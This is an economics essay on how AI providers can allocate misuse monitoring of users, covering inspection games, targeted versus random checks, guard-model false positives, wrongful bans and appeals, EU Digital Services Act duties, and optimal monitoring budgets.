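| User obeys | User gains nothing; provider pays $1 | User gains nothing; no cost |

If every user violated, the provider would check everyone. Then nobody would violate, the provider would stop checking, and users would start violating again. The only equilibrium is mixed, in which both sides act partly at random and neither can do better by changing strategy.

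Let y be the share of accounts the provider checks and x the share of users who violate. Users are indifferent when the gain equals the expected sanction, so 20 = y × 100 and y = 20%. The provider is indifferent when a $1 check prevents $1 of expected harm, so x × 50 = 1 and x = 2%. In general, with a gain g, a sanction s, a checking cost k and harm h,

y = g/s and x = k/h

If the sanction doubles to $200, the provider needs to check only 10% of accounts to keep users indifferent, but 2% of users still violate, because the violation rate x doesn't depend on the sanction. The provider saves 10 cents per account on checks, but it also catches fewer violators, so harm rises from 80 to 90 cents per account and cancels out the saving.

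If a provider could credibly commit to checking slightly more than 20% of accounts, nobody would violate the rules. The checks would cost about 20 cents per account, compared with $1 for checks and harm combined without that commitment. Doubling the sanction would then halve the cost of checking, consistent with Becker's argument.

A promise to monitor is hard to keep if it deters every violation, because the checks would never find anything. Managers would be tempted to give the compute to paying customers, and users who expected this would start violating the rules. Automation helps because software can check every exchange without anyone deciding each day whether to continue. A provider could also publish its rate of deep checks and have an outside auditor confirm it, or give the job to a team with its own budget. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that delegating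 monitoring to a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment, although the supervisor may then collude with the people it supervises.

Real people don't follow the mixed equilibrium exactly. According to the same paper, laboratory experiments confirm that heavier punishment reduces inspection, but offenders also respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game's payoffs using empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) criticises the standard solution for requiring perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise, and models gradual learning instead. The claim in Tsebelis's title is therefore probably too strong. The warning about commitment still seems right, particularly for human review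 and investigations, which a provider can quietly cut.

### Light checks on everyone or deep checks on a few

Even a provider that can commit has to decide how to distribute its checks. According to Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), whether police should tell drivers which stretches of road they are watching depends on how many police there are.

Suppose 1,000 users could each gain $20 from a violation, the sanction is $100, and the provider can run 100 deep checks. If it picks accounts at random and keeps the choice secret, each user faces an expected sanction of $10, which deters nobody. If it instead tells 100 users that it will check them, it deters those 100. With 250 checks, secret random selection raises the expected sanction to $25 and deters all 1,000 users, while announced checks deter only 250. The provider should therefore announce its targets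 when its budget is small, and check accounts secretly at random when the budget is large enough for that to deter everyone.

An AI provider may do best to target a subject instead of a set of accounts. For example, it could announce that every conversation about dangerous pathogens will get a deep check. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has to ask about pathogens, so they can't easily avoid the check by changing the subject. Scammers can write about almost anything, so concentrating checks on particular subjects is less useful against fraud.

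Treating identical people differently can also make sense. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police may do best by picking a group or a period at random and watching it intensively, and finds support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. Suppose half of the 1,000 users would gain $5 and half would gain $20, and the provider can't tell them apart. Checking 10% of accounts deters the first half, but a 5% rate would have done that too, so half the checks add no deterrence.

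The provider could instead choose a third of the accounts by lottery, tell those users about the crackdown, and check 20% of them. That leaves enough checks to cover 5% of the rest. The crackdown deters everyone in the chosen third and the lighter checks deter half of the others, so violations fall from 500 to about 333 with the same number of checks. A crackdown limited to certain weeks works less well if users can wait for it to end.

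Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) uses past behaviour to choose whom to watch. His theory is useful for AI providers because it shows how an enforcer with weak penalties can still get some compliance. Suppose a user gains $20 a month from violating, and the largest penalty is $30. Each month the provider checks 10% of ordinary accounts and 50% of watched ones. An ordinary user caught violating pays nothing but joins the watched group. A watched user caught violating pays $30 and stays in the group. A watched user found obeying has a one-in-five chance of becoming ordinary again.

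A watched user who keeps violating faces an expected penalty of $15 a month, leaving a net gain of only $5. One who obeys returns to the ordinary group after ten months on average, and can then violate for another ten months on average before the next detection. Obeying while watched therefore yields an average of $10 a month, so a patient user does so, and violations fall by half. Overall, the provider checks 30% of accounts each month. If it spread the same checks evenly, the expected penalty would be $9 a month and nobody would obey.

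Anthropic similarly applies more sensitive filters to repeat violators. But a watched user who can open a new ordinary account for $2 will do that instead of behaving well for ten months. A provider could put every new account in the watched group, which would give users a reason to keep a clean record but subject honest newcomers to extra scrutiny. Otherwise, scrutiny based on history is mainly useful for monitoring businesses and verified users.

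### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in India

In 2010 and 2011, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested whether to concentrate drunk-driving checks in one place or spread them across several. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes the randomised experiment, which involved 223 police stations. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always put their checkpoint at the top-ranked place, others rotated it at random among all three, and a control group carried on as usual, with almost no checks. Stations in the first two groups held one to three checkpoints a week, from 7 to 10 pm.

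Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the following 90 days. Rotation produced most of the benefit. Accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36% at stations that rotated, though the fall in deaths was only marginally significant, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. (The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints alone, so the larger figures need some caution.)

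When officers held checkpoints more often at fixed sites, they caught fewer drunk drivers per night. At rotating sites, the number caught stayed roughly steady. Accidents hadn't detectably fallen with the fixed checkpoints, so many drivers had probably changed roads rather than started drinking less. An AI provider that always gives deep checks to the same kind of account could mistake a fall in detections for a fall in misuse, when misusers may have moved to other kinds of account.

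However, on a final night of checks at each station's second-best site, officers at stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than those in the control group, although nobody had checked that road before. Instead of simply moving to the nearest unwatched road, drivers seem to have inferred that a crackdown on one road made others risky too. At stations that had rotated their checkpoints, the reduction was 63%.

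Banerjee and colleagues then estimated drivers' beliefs and simulated other ways to use 20 checkpoints. Drivers initially expected a crackdown to last only about three days. Given those beliefs, the best plan spreads the checkpoints over 100 days, with eight on the main road and twelve on the other two, and cuts drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the campaign raises that to 72%. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about a well-established policy, the best plan would be a 20-day burst with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 97%. These are simulations within one model, but they suggest that a new monitoring programme should be broad and last long enough for people to believe in it.

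Unpredictability also helped in Chile, where Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, in *Slippery Fish*, randomised audits of vendors who sold fish illegally and used mystery shoppers to track sales. Audits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule or, more surprisingly, when they were very frequent, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. A provider should likewise keep the schedule of its deep checks private. Its users probably learn more slowly than the drivers or vendors did, because they see a check only when it leads to a block or a warning.

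### When violators redesign after detection

Chilean vendors adapted to audits in general, whereas *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a violator who adapts after each detection. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign its conduct. The modified violation then continues until the regulator detects it too.

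Because sanctions are capped, the game has three possible equilibria: full compliance, in which the firm never violates; "harm until recognition", in which it violates until it is first detected and then stops; and persistent redesign, in which it incurs each sanction, changes its conduct and continues to violate.

A simplified version shows how a threshold arises. Suppose an operation earns its owner b dollars a day, and the provider recognises the current version with probability q each day. A version then lasts 1/q days on average and earns b/q. When the provider recognises it, the owner suffers a sanction s and can redesign at once for a cost R. Starting the operation pays if b/q > s. Redesigning it pays only if

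b/q > s + R

Suppose b is $100, s is $200, R is $300, and the operation causes $500 of harm a day. The owner redesigns if q is below 20% (100/500) and never starts if q is above 50% (100/200).

| Daily chance of recognition | What the owner does | Days active in the first 180 | Harm | Cases for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesigns every time | 180 | $90,000 | 9 |
| 10% | Redesigns every time | 180 | $90,000 | 18 |
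| 19% | Redesigns every time | 180 | $90,000 | 34 |
| 21% | Stops after the first detection | About 5 | $2,400 | 1 |
| 51% | Never starts | 0 | $0 | 0 |

Going from 5% to 19% nearly quadruples the provider's caseload but prevents no harm, while going to 21% prevents almost all of the harm. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their full model, where AI monitoring can end persistent redesign only when investment crosses a threshold, and smaller investments can produce "congestion rather than deterrence".

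The threshold rises if violators also use AI. If AI cut the cost of a redesign from $300 to $50, the owner in the example would keep going until q reached 40%. A provider with 25% recognition would then go from comfortably above the threshold to well below it without changing anything.

Limited human review can also keep a provider below the threshold. Suppose 100 such operations are active, and each day a guard model flags 30% of them along with 270 innocent accounts. If reviewers can handle only 150 of these 300 cases, the effective chance of recognition is 15%, and all the operations keep redesigning. Making the guard model more sensitive, so that it flagged twice as many operations and twice as many innocent accounts, wouldn't help, because reviewers would then reach only a quarter of the cases. Cutting false flags to 120 would let them review every case and raise the chance of recognition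 to 30%. Jin and colleagues also find that when review capacity is the constraint, the false positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks.

Below the threshold, a small increase in spending averts no harm. A provider that followed the usual advice, to raise spending gradually and stop when the last dollar averts less than a dollar of harm, would therefore stop too early. Suppose ten of these operations are active, and raising recognition from 5% to 21% costs $400,000. The full increase would avert about $876,000 of harm in 180 days, but the first $350,000 might avert none. A provider that judged itself by the number of bans would make the opposite mistake and consider the first $350,000 very successful, even if it averted no harm.

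It makes more sense to estimate what violators earn, what they lose from a sanction and how easily they can redesign before deciding whether crossing the threshold is worth all the monitoring it requires. If it isn't, the provider should spend little on repeatedly punishing these violators. If the estimates are too uncertain, the provider can test the idea by monitoring one subject or type of fraud intensively enough to cross the threshold there, instead of adding a little monitoring everywhere.

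The sharp threshold is a simplification, because violators differ. If their individual thresholds were spread evenly between 10% and 40%, each extra percentage point in that range would stop about a thirtieth of them, so gradual increases would show results. The example also leaves out blocking, which can prevent harm at any level of detection. Spending is most likely to be wasted where the provider relies on finding and banning accounts afterwards.

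A related law article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct. It argues that the same is true of phishing and investment scams. For a provider, this favours spending on investigators and on retraining guard models soon after a new scheme appears, since an old classifier may not recognise the scheme even if it checks more text.

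### Checking in order to learn

To recognise a new scheme, a provider has to check where it expects to find nothing. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies how much of this checking is worthwhile. In its model, the risk of violations switches between high and low, and the enforcer cannot see the switches. Each detection proves that the risk is currently high. A period of checking without detections suggests that the risk has fallen, but an enforcer that stops checking learns nothing.

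Suppose intensive monitoring of a subject costs $1,000 a day. A new weakness is circulating about half the time, and while it is, violations cause $4,000 of harm a day unless the provider monitors. On any one day, monitoring saves more than it costs if the chance that a weakness is circulating exceeds 25%. A short-sighted provider would monitor fully while its estimate of that chance was above 25% and ease off when it fell to that level.

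Che and colleagues prove that this policy costs as much in the long run as ignoring the data and monitoring every day. When the estimate is 25%, the expected harm from not monitoring is exactly $1,000, so monitoring less saves nothing. The provider would save money only if its estimate fell below 25%, but that requires further checks, and it has just reduced those. Meanwhile, a new weakness may have appeared.

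Under the best policy, the provider keeps checking below the 25% point, because checks also improve later decisions. When the estimate reaches a lower cutoff, the provider keeps up partial monitoring instead of stopping. This reduces total costs when the risk is in a middle range. The data doesn't change the long-run decision when violations are rare enough that the provider should eventually stop monitoring, or common enough that it should never ease off.

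Checking to learn also helps with the commitment problem in the inspection game, because a provider that wants data has its own reason to check more than the immediate harm would justify. Users who understand this violate less, and heavier penalties once again reduce violations. The benefit disappears if users can see the same detection history as the provider, because they can then adapt to its current suspicions. A provider should therefore be cautious about publishing detailed, up-to-date figures on what it has caught in each subject, although it could show them to an auditor.

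Outside information is valuable for the same reason. When victims or other companies report violations, even a short-sighted provider can learn about subjects it isn't checking. Che and colleagues suggest dividing a budget among many subjects by giving each one a priority score, equal to the highest monitoring cost at which checking it would still be worthwhile. The score accounts for what the provider would learn, and it can rise while a subject goes unchecked, so a subject that looks safe isn't ignored indefinitely.

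### Objections to targeting

Targeting can greatly increase the number of violations found per check. Che and colleagues cite the example of New York City, which used a model based on linked municipal data to choose which buildings to inspect for illegal subdivision. The share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. But that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous buildings the model ranked too low to inspect.

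Detection data can make a poor allocation of checks look correct, because a provider finds more violators where it checks more accounts. Suppose two groups of 10,000 accounts each include 100 violators, and the provider gives deep checks to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It will find about 90 violators in the first group and 10 in the second. If it then allocates next month's checks in proportion to the violators it found, it will repeat the same split indefinitely, although the groups have the same violation rate. Comparing violators found per check would reveal the mistake, but the provider can't make that comparison for a group it never checks.

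Profiling is a problem even when the data is accurate. If 1% of accounts in one country violate a rule and 0.5% do in another, checking the first country finds twice as many violators per check, but 99% of the people who get the extra scrutiny are innocent. An opinion article, TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement*, warns that automated enforcement could look neutral while falling mostly on marginalised groups. Adding a human reviewer doesn't reliably fix this, because human review of automated decisions isn't always meaningful, as a report for ACUS (2024), the US agency that studies administrative procedure, points out. Targeting by what users ask for seems easier to defend than targeting by nationality or language, because users choose what they ask for.

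Violators can predict targeted monitoring if they can work out the rule. According to *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), they will adapt when the expected fall in their detection probability exceeds the cost of adapting divided by the penalty. If adapting costs $10 and the penalty is $50, adapting has to reduce the probability of detection by more than 20 percentage points. With a $500 penalty, the threshold falls to two points, so heavier penalties make adaptation more likely. Giving more weight to older evidence reduces the incentive to adapt, because violators can't change what they have already done, but older evidence is less useful when risks change quickly.

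An enforcer can look for signs that people have learned its rule. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms facing different kinds of regulator. Under the adaptive rules, the regulator changes the threshold and audit rate when harm rises or firms cluster near the boundary. A provider could likewise investigate if unusually many accounts scored just below the level that triggers a review.

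Reserving some deep checks for randomly chosen accounts reduces all three problems. Every group then has some chance of being checked, and the provider can estimate the violation rate without relying on its earlier suspicions. If 1% of accounts are in violation, 10,000 random checks would normally give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. The random share shouldn't be large, though, because well-targeted checks usually prevent more harm, as they did in the Gujarat factory experiment.

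## Mistaken flags and wrongful bans

A user who obeys the rules can still lose an account by mistake. This hurts the user, and it also weakens deterrence, because obeying the rules no longer guarantees that the user avoids the sanction. If violators lose their accounts with probability p and innocent users with probability e, breaking the rules raises the chance of a ban by only p − e. A person therefore offends if

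g > (p − e) × s

Suppose a sanction costs the user $200, an account that breaks the rules has a 20% chance (p) of being sanctioned, and an account that follows them has a 5% chance (e) of being sanctioned by mistake. With these invented figures, offending adds $30 to the user's expected loss, instead of the $40 it would add if there were no mistaken sanctions.

The economist Ivan Png showed in 1986 that punishing one more innocent person in a hundred weakens deterrence exactly as much as missing one more offender in a hundred, as Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) explain in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*.

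Errors can push the best detection budget in either direction, according to Polinsky and Shavell. The enforcer needs more detection to deter the same number of people, but each unit of detection also achieves less. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 potential offenders, suppose errors cut the deterrent effect of detection by a fifth. With a $60 penalty, the best budget falls from $1.10 million to $0.88 million, because detection has become a worse buy. With a $200 penalty, it rises from $0.69 million to $0.98 million, because deterring everyone is still worthwhile and now takes more detection. (These budgets leave out the harm to innocent users.)

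Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that offenders can suffer mistaken punishment too. A burglar may go to prison for someone else's burglary, so the risk of such mistakes doesn't make honesty less attractive relative to crime. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real culprit goes free, which lowers the chance that offenders are punished for their own crimes.

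That reply rarely applies to guard models, because most false positives are harmless exchanges that the model misclassified, with no violation by anyone. This can happen to violators' harmless exchanges too. Mistaken bans still weaken deterrence, because a user can lose an account only once, but the effect is serious only when mistakes are common. If a user already has a 40% chance of a mistaken ban, a violation that alone carries a 90% chance of a ban raises the total to 94%, an increase of 54 points. If the chance of a mistaken ban is only 1%, the increase is about 89 points.

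*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested the effects of missed and wrongful fines on students who could each steal €10 from another participant. When every thief paid a €10 fine and no honest participant did, 29% stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief paid but honest participants also had a 50% chance of a fine, 87% stole. In a second experiment, with different students facing each kind of error, 75% stole with missed fines and 92% with wrongful fines.

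The two errors seem to have had different effects because the students disliked risk. An honest student might have ended up with nothing, while stealing guaranteed €10. The experiment confirms that punishing honest people encourages offending. But with 50% error rates, theft paid more on average than honesty, so the results don't show how much a 1% error rate would encourage offending.

### Legitimate uses that people give up

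Some people never consider breaking a rule but worry that a guard model will flag them by mistake. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* adds such people to the enforcement model. They give up any use that is worth less to them than its expected sanction, e × s. In an invented example, a nurse who would lose $2,000 from a ban, and who faced a 0.1% chance of one each time she asked about overdoses, would stop asking questions worth less than $2 to her. Kaplow gives the similar example of doctors who might avoid high-risk patients for fear of mistaken malpractice claims.

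An enforcer that accepts weaker evidence deters more violations but also discourages more legitimate activity. At the best evidence threshold, a small further relaxation would bring equal gains and losses:

violations deterred × (h − p × s) = legitimate uses lost × e × s

A provider should accept weaker evidence for more harmful violations, such as those involving weapons, than for spam, and demand stronger evidence when many people have legitimate reasons to do something similar. Kaplow concludes that no fixed standard of proof, such as "more likely than not" or 95% certainty, is right for every rule.

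In this model, a provider can maintain deterrence by accepting weaker evidence or by increasing detection. More monitoring compute is therefore valuable partly because it lets the provider require stronger evidence without losing deterrence.

Kaplow adds that the risk of discouraging innocent people can favour heavier penalties, because these allow the enforcer to demand stronger proof. Polinsky and Shavell, by contrast, argue that the risk of mistaken fines can justify much lower fines if people dislike risk, because innocent people usually far outnumber offenders. The case for restraint seems stronger for bans, because the user's loss, unlike a fine, is not a gain to anyone else.

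Kaplow's basic model treats penalties as costless, so it counts only the legitimate uses that people give up. With a ban, the provider also has to count what wrongly banned users lose. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that costly punishment makes convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one, because only the conviction adds the cost of the punishment. Suppose a provider has a million innocent users and accepts slightly weaker evidence, which raises their chance of a ban by 0.1 percentage points. If each of the 1,000 extra wrongful bans costs the user $200, the change has to prevent 400 violations that cause $500 of harm each just to cover that loss. (These figures are invented.)

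### Why most flags can be wrong

In the earlier example of scarce human review, there were more than 100 mistaken flags for every correct one. Most of a guard model's flags can still be mistaken, even with a far lower false positive rate, if violations are rarer. Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is a violation, and the guard model catches 90% of violations and flags 0.05% of innocent exchanges. (These figures are invented, but Anthropic's production classifier refused a share of traffic similar to that 0.05%.) Ten million exchanges then contain 100 violations. The guard model catches 90 of them and also flags about 5,000 innocent exchanges, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct.

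Catching every violation would raise that share only to 2.0%, while cutting mistaken flags to a tenth would raise it to 15%. A provider that wants to use flags as evidence against users should therefore spend extra compute mainly on ruling out innocent explanations.

At a 0.05% false positive rate, an innocent user with 1,000 exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) if the errors are independent. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several classifiers at once, each for a different type of harm. If ten classifiers each flagged a different 0.05% of innocent exchanges, the same user would have a 99% chance of at least one flag.

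How well requiring several flags before a ban prevents wrongful bans depends on how mistaken flags are distributed among users. The table compares independent errors with a case in which 1% of users, such as toxicologists and security engineers, receive all the mistaken flags. In that case, the guard model mistakenly flags 5% of those users' exchanges, so the average across all users is still 0.05%.

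| Flags needed for a ban | Innocent users banned if errors are independent | Innocent users banned if 1% receive all the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1% |

When the errors are concentrated among a few people, most users are safe, but 1% of users collect about 50 flags each and would lose their accounts under any of these rules. For these users, more flags are barely any evidence of guilt, because the guard model is repeating the same mistake. A provider would learn more by checking whether the user has an obvious professional reason for the questions.

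### Weak evidence for a block, strong evidence for a ban

If only 1.8% of flags are correct, should a provider act on them at all? That depends on what the action costs an innocent user. Write q for the probability that a flag is correct, B for the harm the action prevents if it is, and L for an innocent user's loss if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when q × B exceeds (1 − q) × L, or

q > L/(L + B)

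Suppose a block prevents $500 of harm and costs an innocent user 50 cents of inconvenience. It is worthwhile if more than 0.1% of flags are correct, so a 1.8% chance is plenty. A ban that also prevents $500 of future harm, but costs an innocent user $1,000, requires a 67% chance. The same flag can therefore justify a block but come nowhere near justifying a ban. (These figures are invented, and the rule leaves out deterrence and the legitimate uses that people give up.)

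The gap narrows for the worst violations. If a ban would prevent an expected $1 million of harm, the formula would justify one at a probability of 0.1%. But a provider can usually block the response and suspend the account for a day while someone investigates, which gives most of the protection and harms an innocent user far less than a permanent ban.

Legal scholars have made similar arguments about courts. In *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, Sarel (2020) cites earlier work arguing that the standard of proof should rise with the sanction, and that punishing defendants more heavily when they are more likely to be guilty can increase deterrence. Sarel also found that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants, which suggests that judges already consider doubts about guilt when sentencing.

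A provider could likewise scrutinize a user more closely when the case is weak, suspend them when it is stronger and ban them only when it is nearly certain. This works badly for innocent people who look guilty. Among the exonerated defendants, those with more evidence against them had received longer sentences. The toxicologist with 50 mistaken flags would also face a harsher penalty if the provider treated the number of flags as proof.

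### What human review adds

*Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017) studies cases that pass through several stages, where each further stage produces information but imposes costs on both the government and the defendant. The best rule for continuing a case differs from the best rule for imposing the final sanction. A guard model's first flag should therefore lead to another check if that check is likely to be worth its cost, even when the user is probably innocent.

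Human review is a poor safeguard if reviewers see only what the guard model saw. Return to the 5,090 flags from ten million exchanges, and suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirm 2% of the innocent exchanges. They would confirm 81 violations and 100 mistakes, so 55% of the people they found guilty would be innocent. To be right 95% of the time, they could wrongly confirm only about 4 of the 5,000 innocent exchanges. At ten minutes per case, the work would also take about 850 hours. (The review figures are invented.)

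Review helps much more when it adds new evidence. A person can read the rest of the account's history, look up the business that owns the account, or ask the user for an explanation. An automated investigator could do some of this at lower cost, so human reviewers could concentrate on accounts that still looked suspicious.

### The costs implied by Google's error weights

When developers choose a threshold, they have to decide how bad each kind of error is. In their study of cyberattack monitors for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to the rate of missed attacks, 2 to the rate of false positives on harmless security questions, and 50 to the rate of false positives on ordinary requests. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

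Google's researchers weight the rate of mistaken flags ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, but there are far more ordinary requests than attacks. If there are 100,000 ordinary requests per attack (an invented figure), the weights imply that one missed attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken flags (100,000 × 5/50). If a mistaken flag cost 10 cents, a missed attack would cost $1,000. With only 1,000 ordinary requests per attack, the implied cost would be $10.

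Kramár and colleagues consider occasional mistakes on harmless security questions acceptable and give them a low weight of 2. Each mistake can still count heavily under that weight, depending on how common such questions are. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, a mistake on one counts 40 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary request. If they make up 4%, the two count about equally. To state a social cost properly, a developer would have to publish its estimates of how common each kind of request is, along with the weights.

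The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the monitors were missing too many. With the higher weight, their selected probe missed 8.6% of plain attack requests instead of 16.7%, but its false positives rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary coding requests and from 2.0% to 6.7% on short, harmless security questions.

With 100,000 ordinary requests per attack, that means about 6,000 extra mistaken flags for each extra attack caught. The first weights implied that a missed attack was as bad as 2,000 mistaken flags, so the trade would not be worthwhile under them, but it is under the later weights. The probe's accuracy can't determine which weights are right. Kaplow also warns against giving each kind of error a fixed weight, because the harm it does depends on how people respond to the threshold.

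### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The last two columns are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
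| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, started reviewing appeals more generously, or reversed one large batch of mistaken bans.

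Not all of the bans are for misuse. In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic gave violations of its Usage Policy as the reason for enforcement. By the January 2026 update, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned bans equal to 0.37% of the number it issued, but this ratio doesn't measure how often its bans are wrong. Many innocent users probably never appeal, particularly if opening a new free account is easier. Reviewers can also reject valid appeals or accept bad ones, and some of the appeals they decide may be about bans issued before 2026.

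Suppose every overturned ban was a mistake. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of them succeeded, the 42,000 overturned bans would imply about 93,000 wrongful ones, or 0.8% of all bans. If a tenth appealed and half of them succeeded, there would be 840,000, or 7.4%. These appeal and success rates are invented, but neither set seems absurd, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of nine.

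To calculate e, the chance that an innocent user loses an account, the provider would have to divide a correct count of wrongful bans by the number of innocent accounts, rather than by the number of bans. If the provider wrongly banned 840,000 of 100 million innocent users (another invented figure), e would be 0.84%.

A provider could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. The reviewers shouldn't know the original decision, so the provider would have to mix in some accounts it had investigated and cleared. If 5% of bans were mistaken, a sample of 1,000 bans would usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%, assuming the reviewers judged correctly.

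### Duties under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on content moderation, gives some banned users procedural rights. A hosting service, which stores users' information, must generally give reasons when it suspends or closes an account over content that is illegal or breaks its terms. It must explain the facts behind the decision, say whether it used automated tools, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

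Online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small businesses. They must give users at least six months after a decision to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so software can't decide a complaint alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period.

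It's less clear how far these rules apply to AI services, because the Act regulates intermediaries that carry, store or distribute other people's information. A private conversation with a chatbot fits that description less easily than a feature for publishing or sharing content. Anthropic treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered, and its report under the Act leaves out moderation of the rest. A user's right to an explanation or an independent review may therefore depend on which feature led to the ban.

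The Act also requires the services it covers to include indicators of accuracy and possible error rate in their reports on automated moderation. These indicators would be more useful than the number of successful appeals for setting an evidence threshold, provided that companies measured errors among users who never complained.

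## The provider's budget and society's budget

A provider may know exactly how much harm misuse causes and still spend too little on monitoring, because other people suffer most of that harm. To see how much this matters, return to the invented example of 10,000 people who could cause $5 million of harm between them, with a provider that blocks violations but imposes no sanction. Write H for the yearly harm without monitoring and m for the monitoring budget, both in millions of dollars. Society wants to minimise

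H × exp(−m) + m

The last dollar spent prevents a dollar of harm when H × exp(−m) = 1, so the best budget is m = ln H. With H = 5, that is $1.61 million, as before.

If the provider bears only a share k of the harm, through channels such as lawsuits and bad publicity, it minimises k × H × exp(−m) + m and therefore spends ln(k × H). It spends $0.41 million if it bears 30% of the harm, and nothing if it bears 20% or less, because even the first dollar of monitoring would then save it no more than a dollar.

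Suppose also that serving users costs $100 million a year and the whole monitoring budget goes to guard-model compute. Each million dollars spent on monitoring then adds one percentage point to the monitoring share.

| Share of harm the provider bears | Budget | Detection | Remaining harm | Harm plus budget | Monitoring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society's choice) | $1.61m | 80% | $1.00m | $2.61m | 1.6% |
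| 60% | $1.10m | 67% | $1.67m | $2.77m | 1.1% |
| 30% | $0.41m | 33% | $3.33m | $3.74m | 0.4% |
| 20% or less | $0 | 0% | $5.00m | $5.00m | 0% |

If a provider bears 60% of the harm, society loses only about $160,000 more than it would with an ideal provider. Most of the loss comes from providers that bear very little of the harm, so the law doesn't have to make a company pay for all the harm to get it to set a reasonable budget.

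The right share also depends on who uses the service. Suppose the service doubles in size, and reaching any given detection probability costs twice as much. If misuse doubles too, the best budget doubles and the share stays at 1.6%. If all the new users are honest, the best budget rises only to $1.83 million, and the share falls to 0.9%.

Better technology makes monitoring shares even harder to compare. If a new monitor cost a tenth as much for the same detection, society's best budget would be $0.39 million, enough to block 98% of violations. The provider in the table that bears 30% of the harm would report almost the same monitoring share, about 0.4%, but block only 33% of violations.

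### How much depends on the detection curve

These budgets are based on the assumption that undetected harm falls exponentially, so each extra million dollars removes 63% of what is left. That may be too optimistic for determined offenders. If undetected harm instead falls as 1/√(1 + m), where m is monitoring spending in millions of dollars, the first million removes 29% of the harm and later millions remove much less.

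| | Exponential curve | Square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best budget if H = 5 | $1.61m | $0.84m |
| Best budget if H = 1,000 | $6.9m | $62m |
| Detection at that budget, H = 1,000 | 99.9% | 87% |
| Remaining harm, H = 1,000 | $1m | $126m |

Slower returns are a reason to spend less on monitoring when the harm is small but far more when it is large, because so much harm then remains after the first, most effective spending. At $6.9 million, another dollar averts only $1 of harm on the exponential curve but about $22 on the square-root curve.

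If H is 1,000, spending too little is the more expensive mistake. If the provider spends $6.9 million when the square-root curve is correct, harm and budget together come to $175 million more than necessary. If it spends $62 million when the exponential curve is correct, it wastes $54 million. A provider that thought the curves equally likely should spend about $39 million.

Slow returns also widen the gap between private and social budgets. With H = 1,000, a provider that bears 30% of the harm spends $1.2 million too little under the exponential curve and about $35 million too little under the square-root curve.

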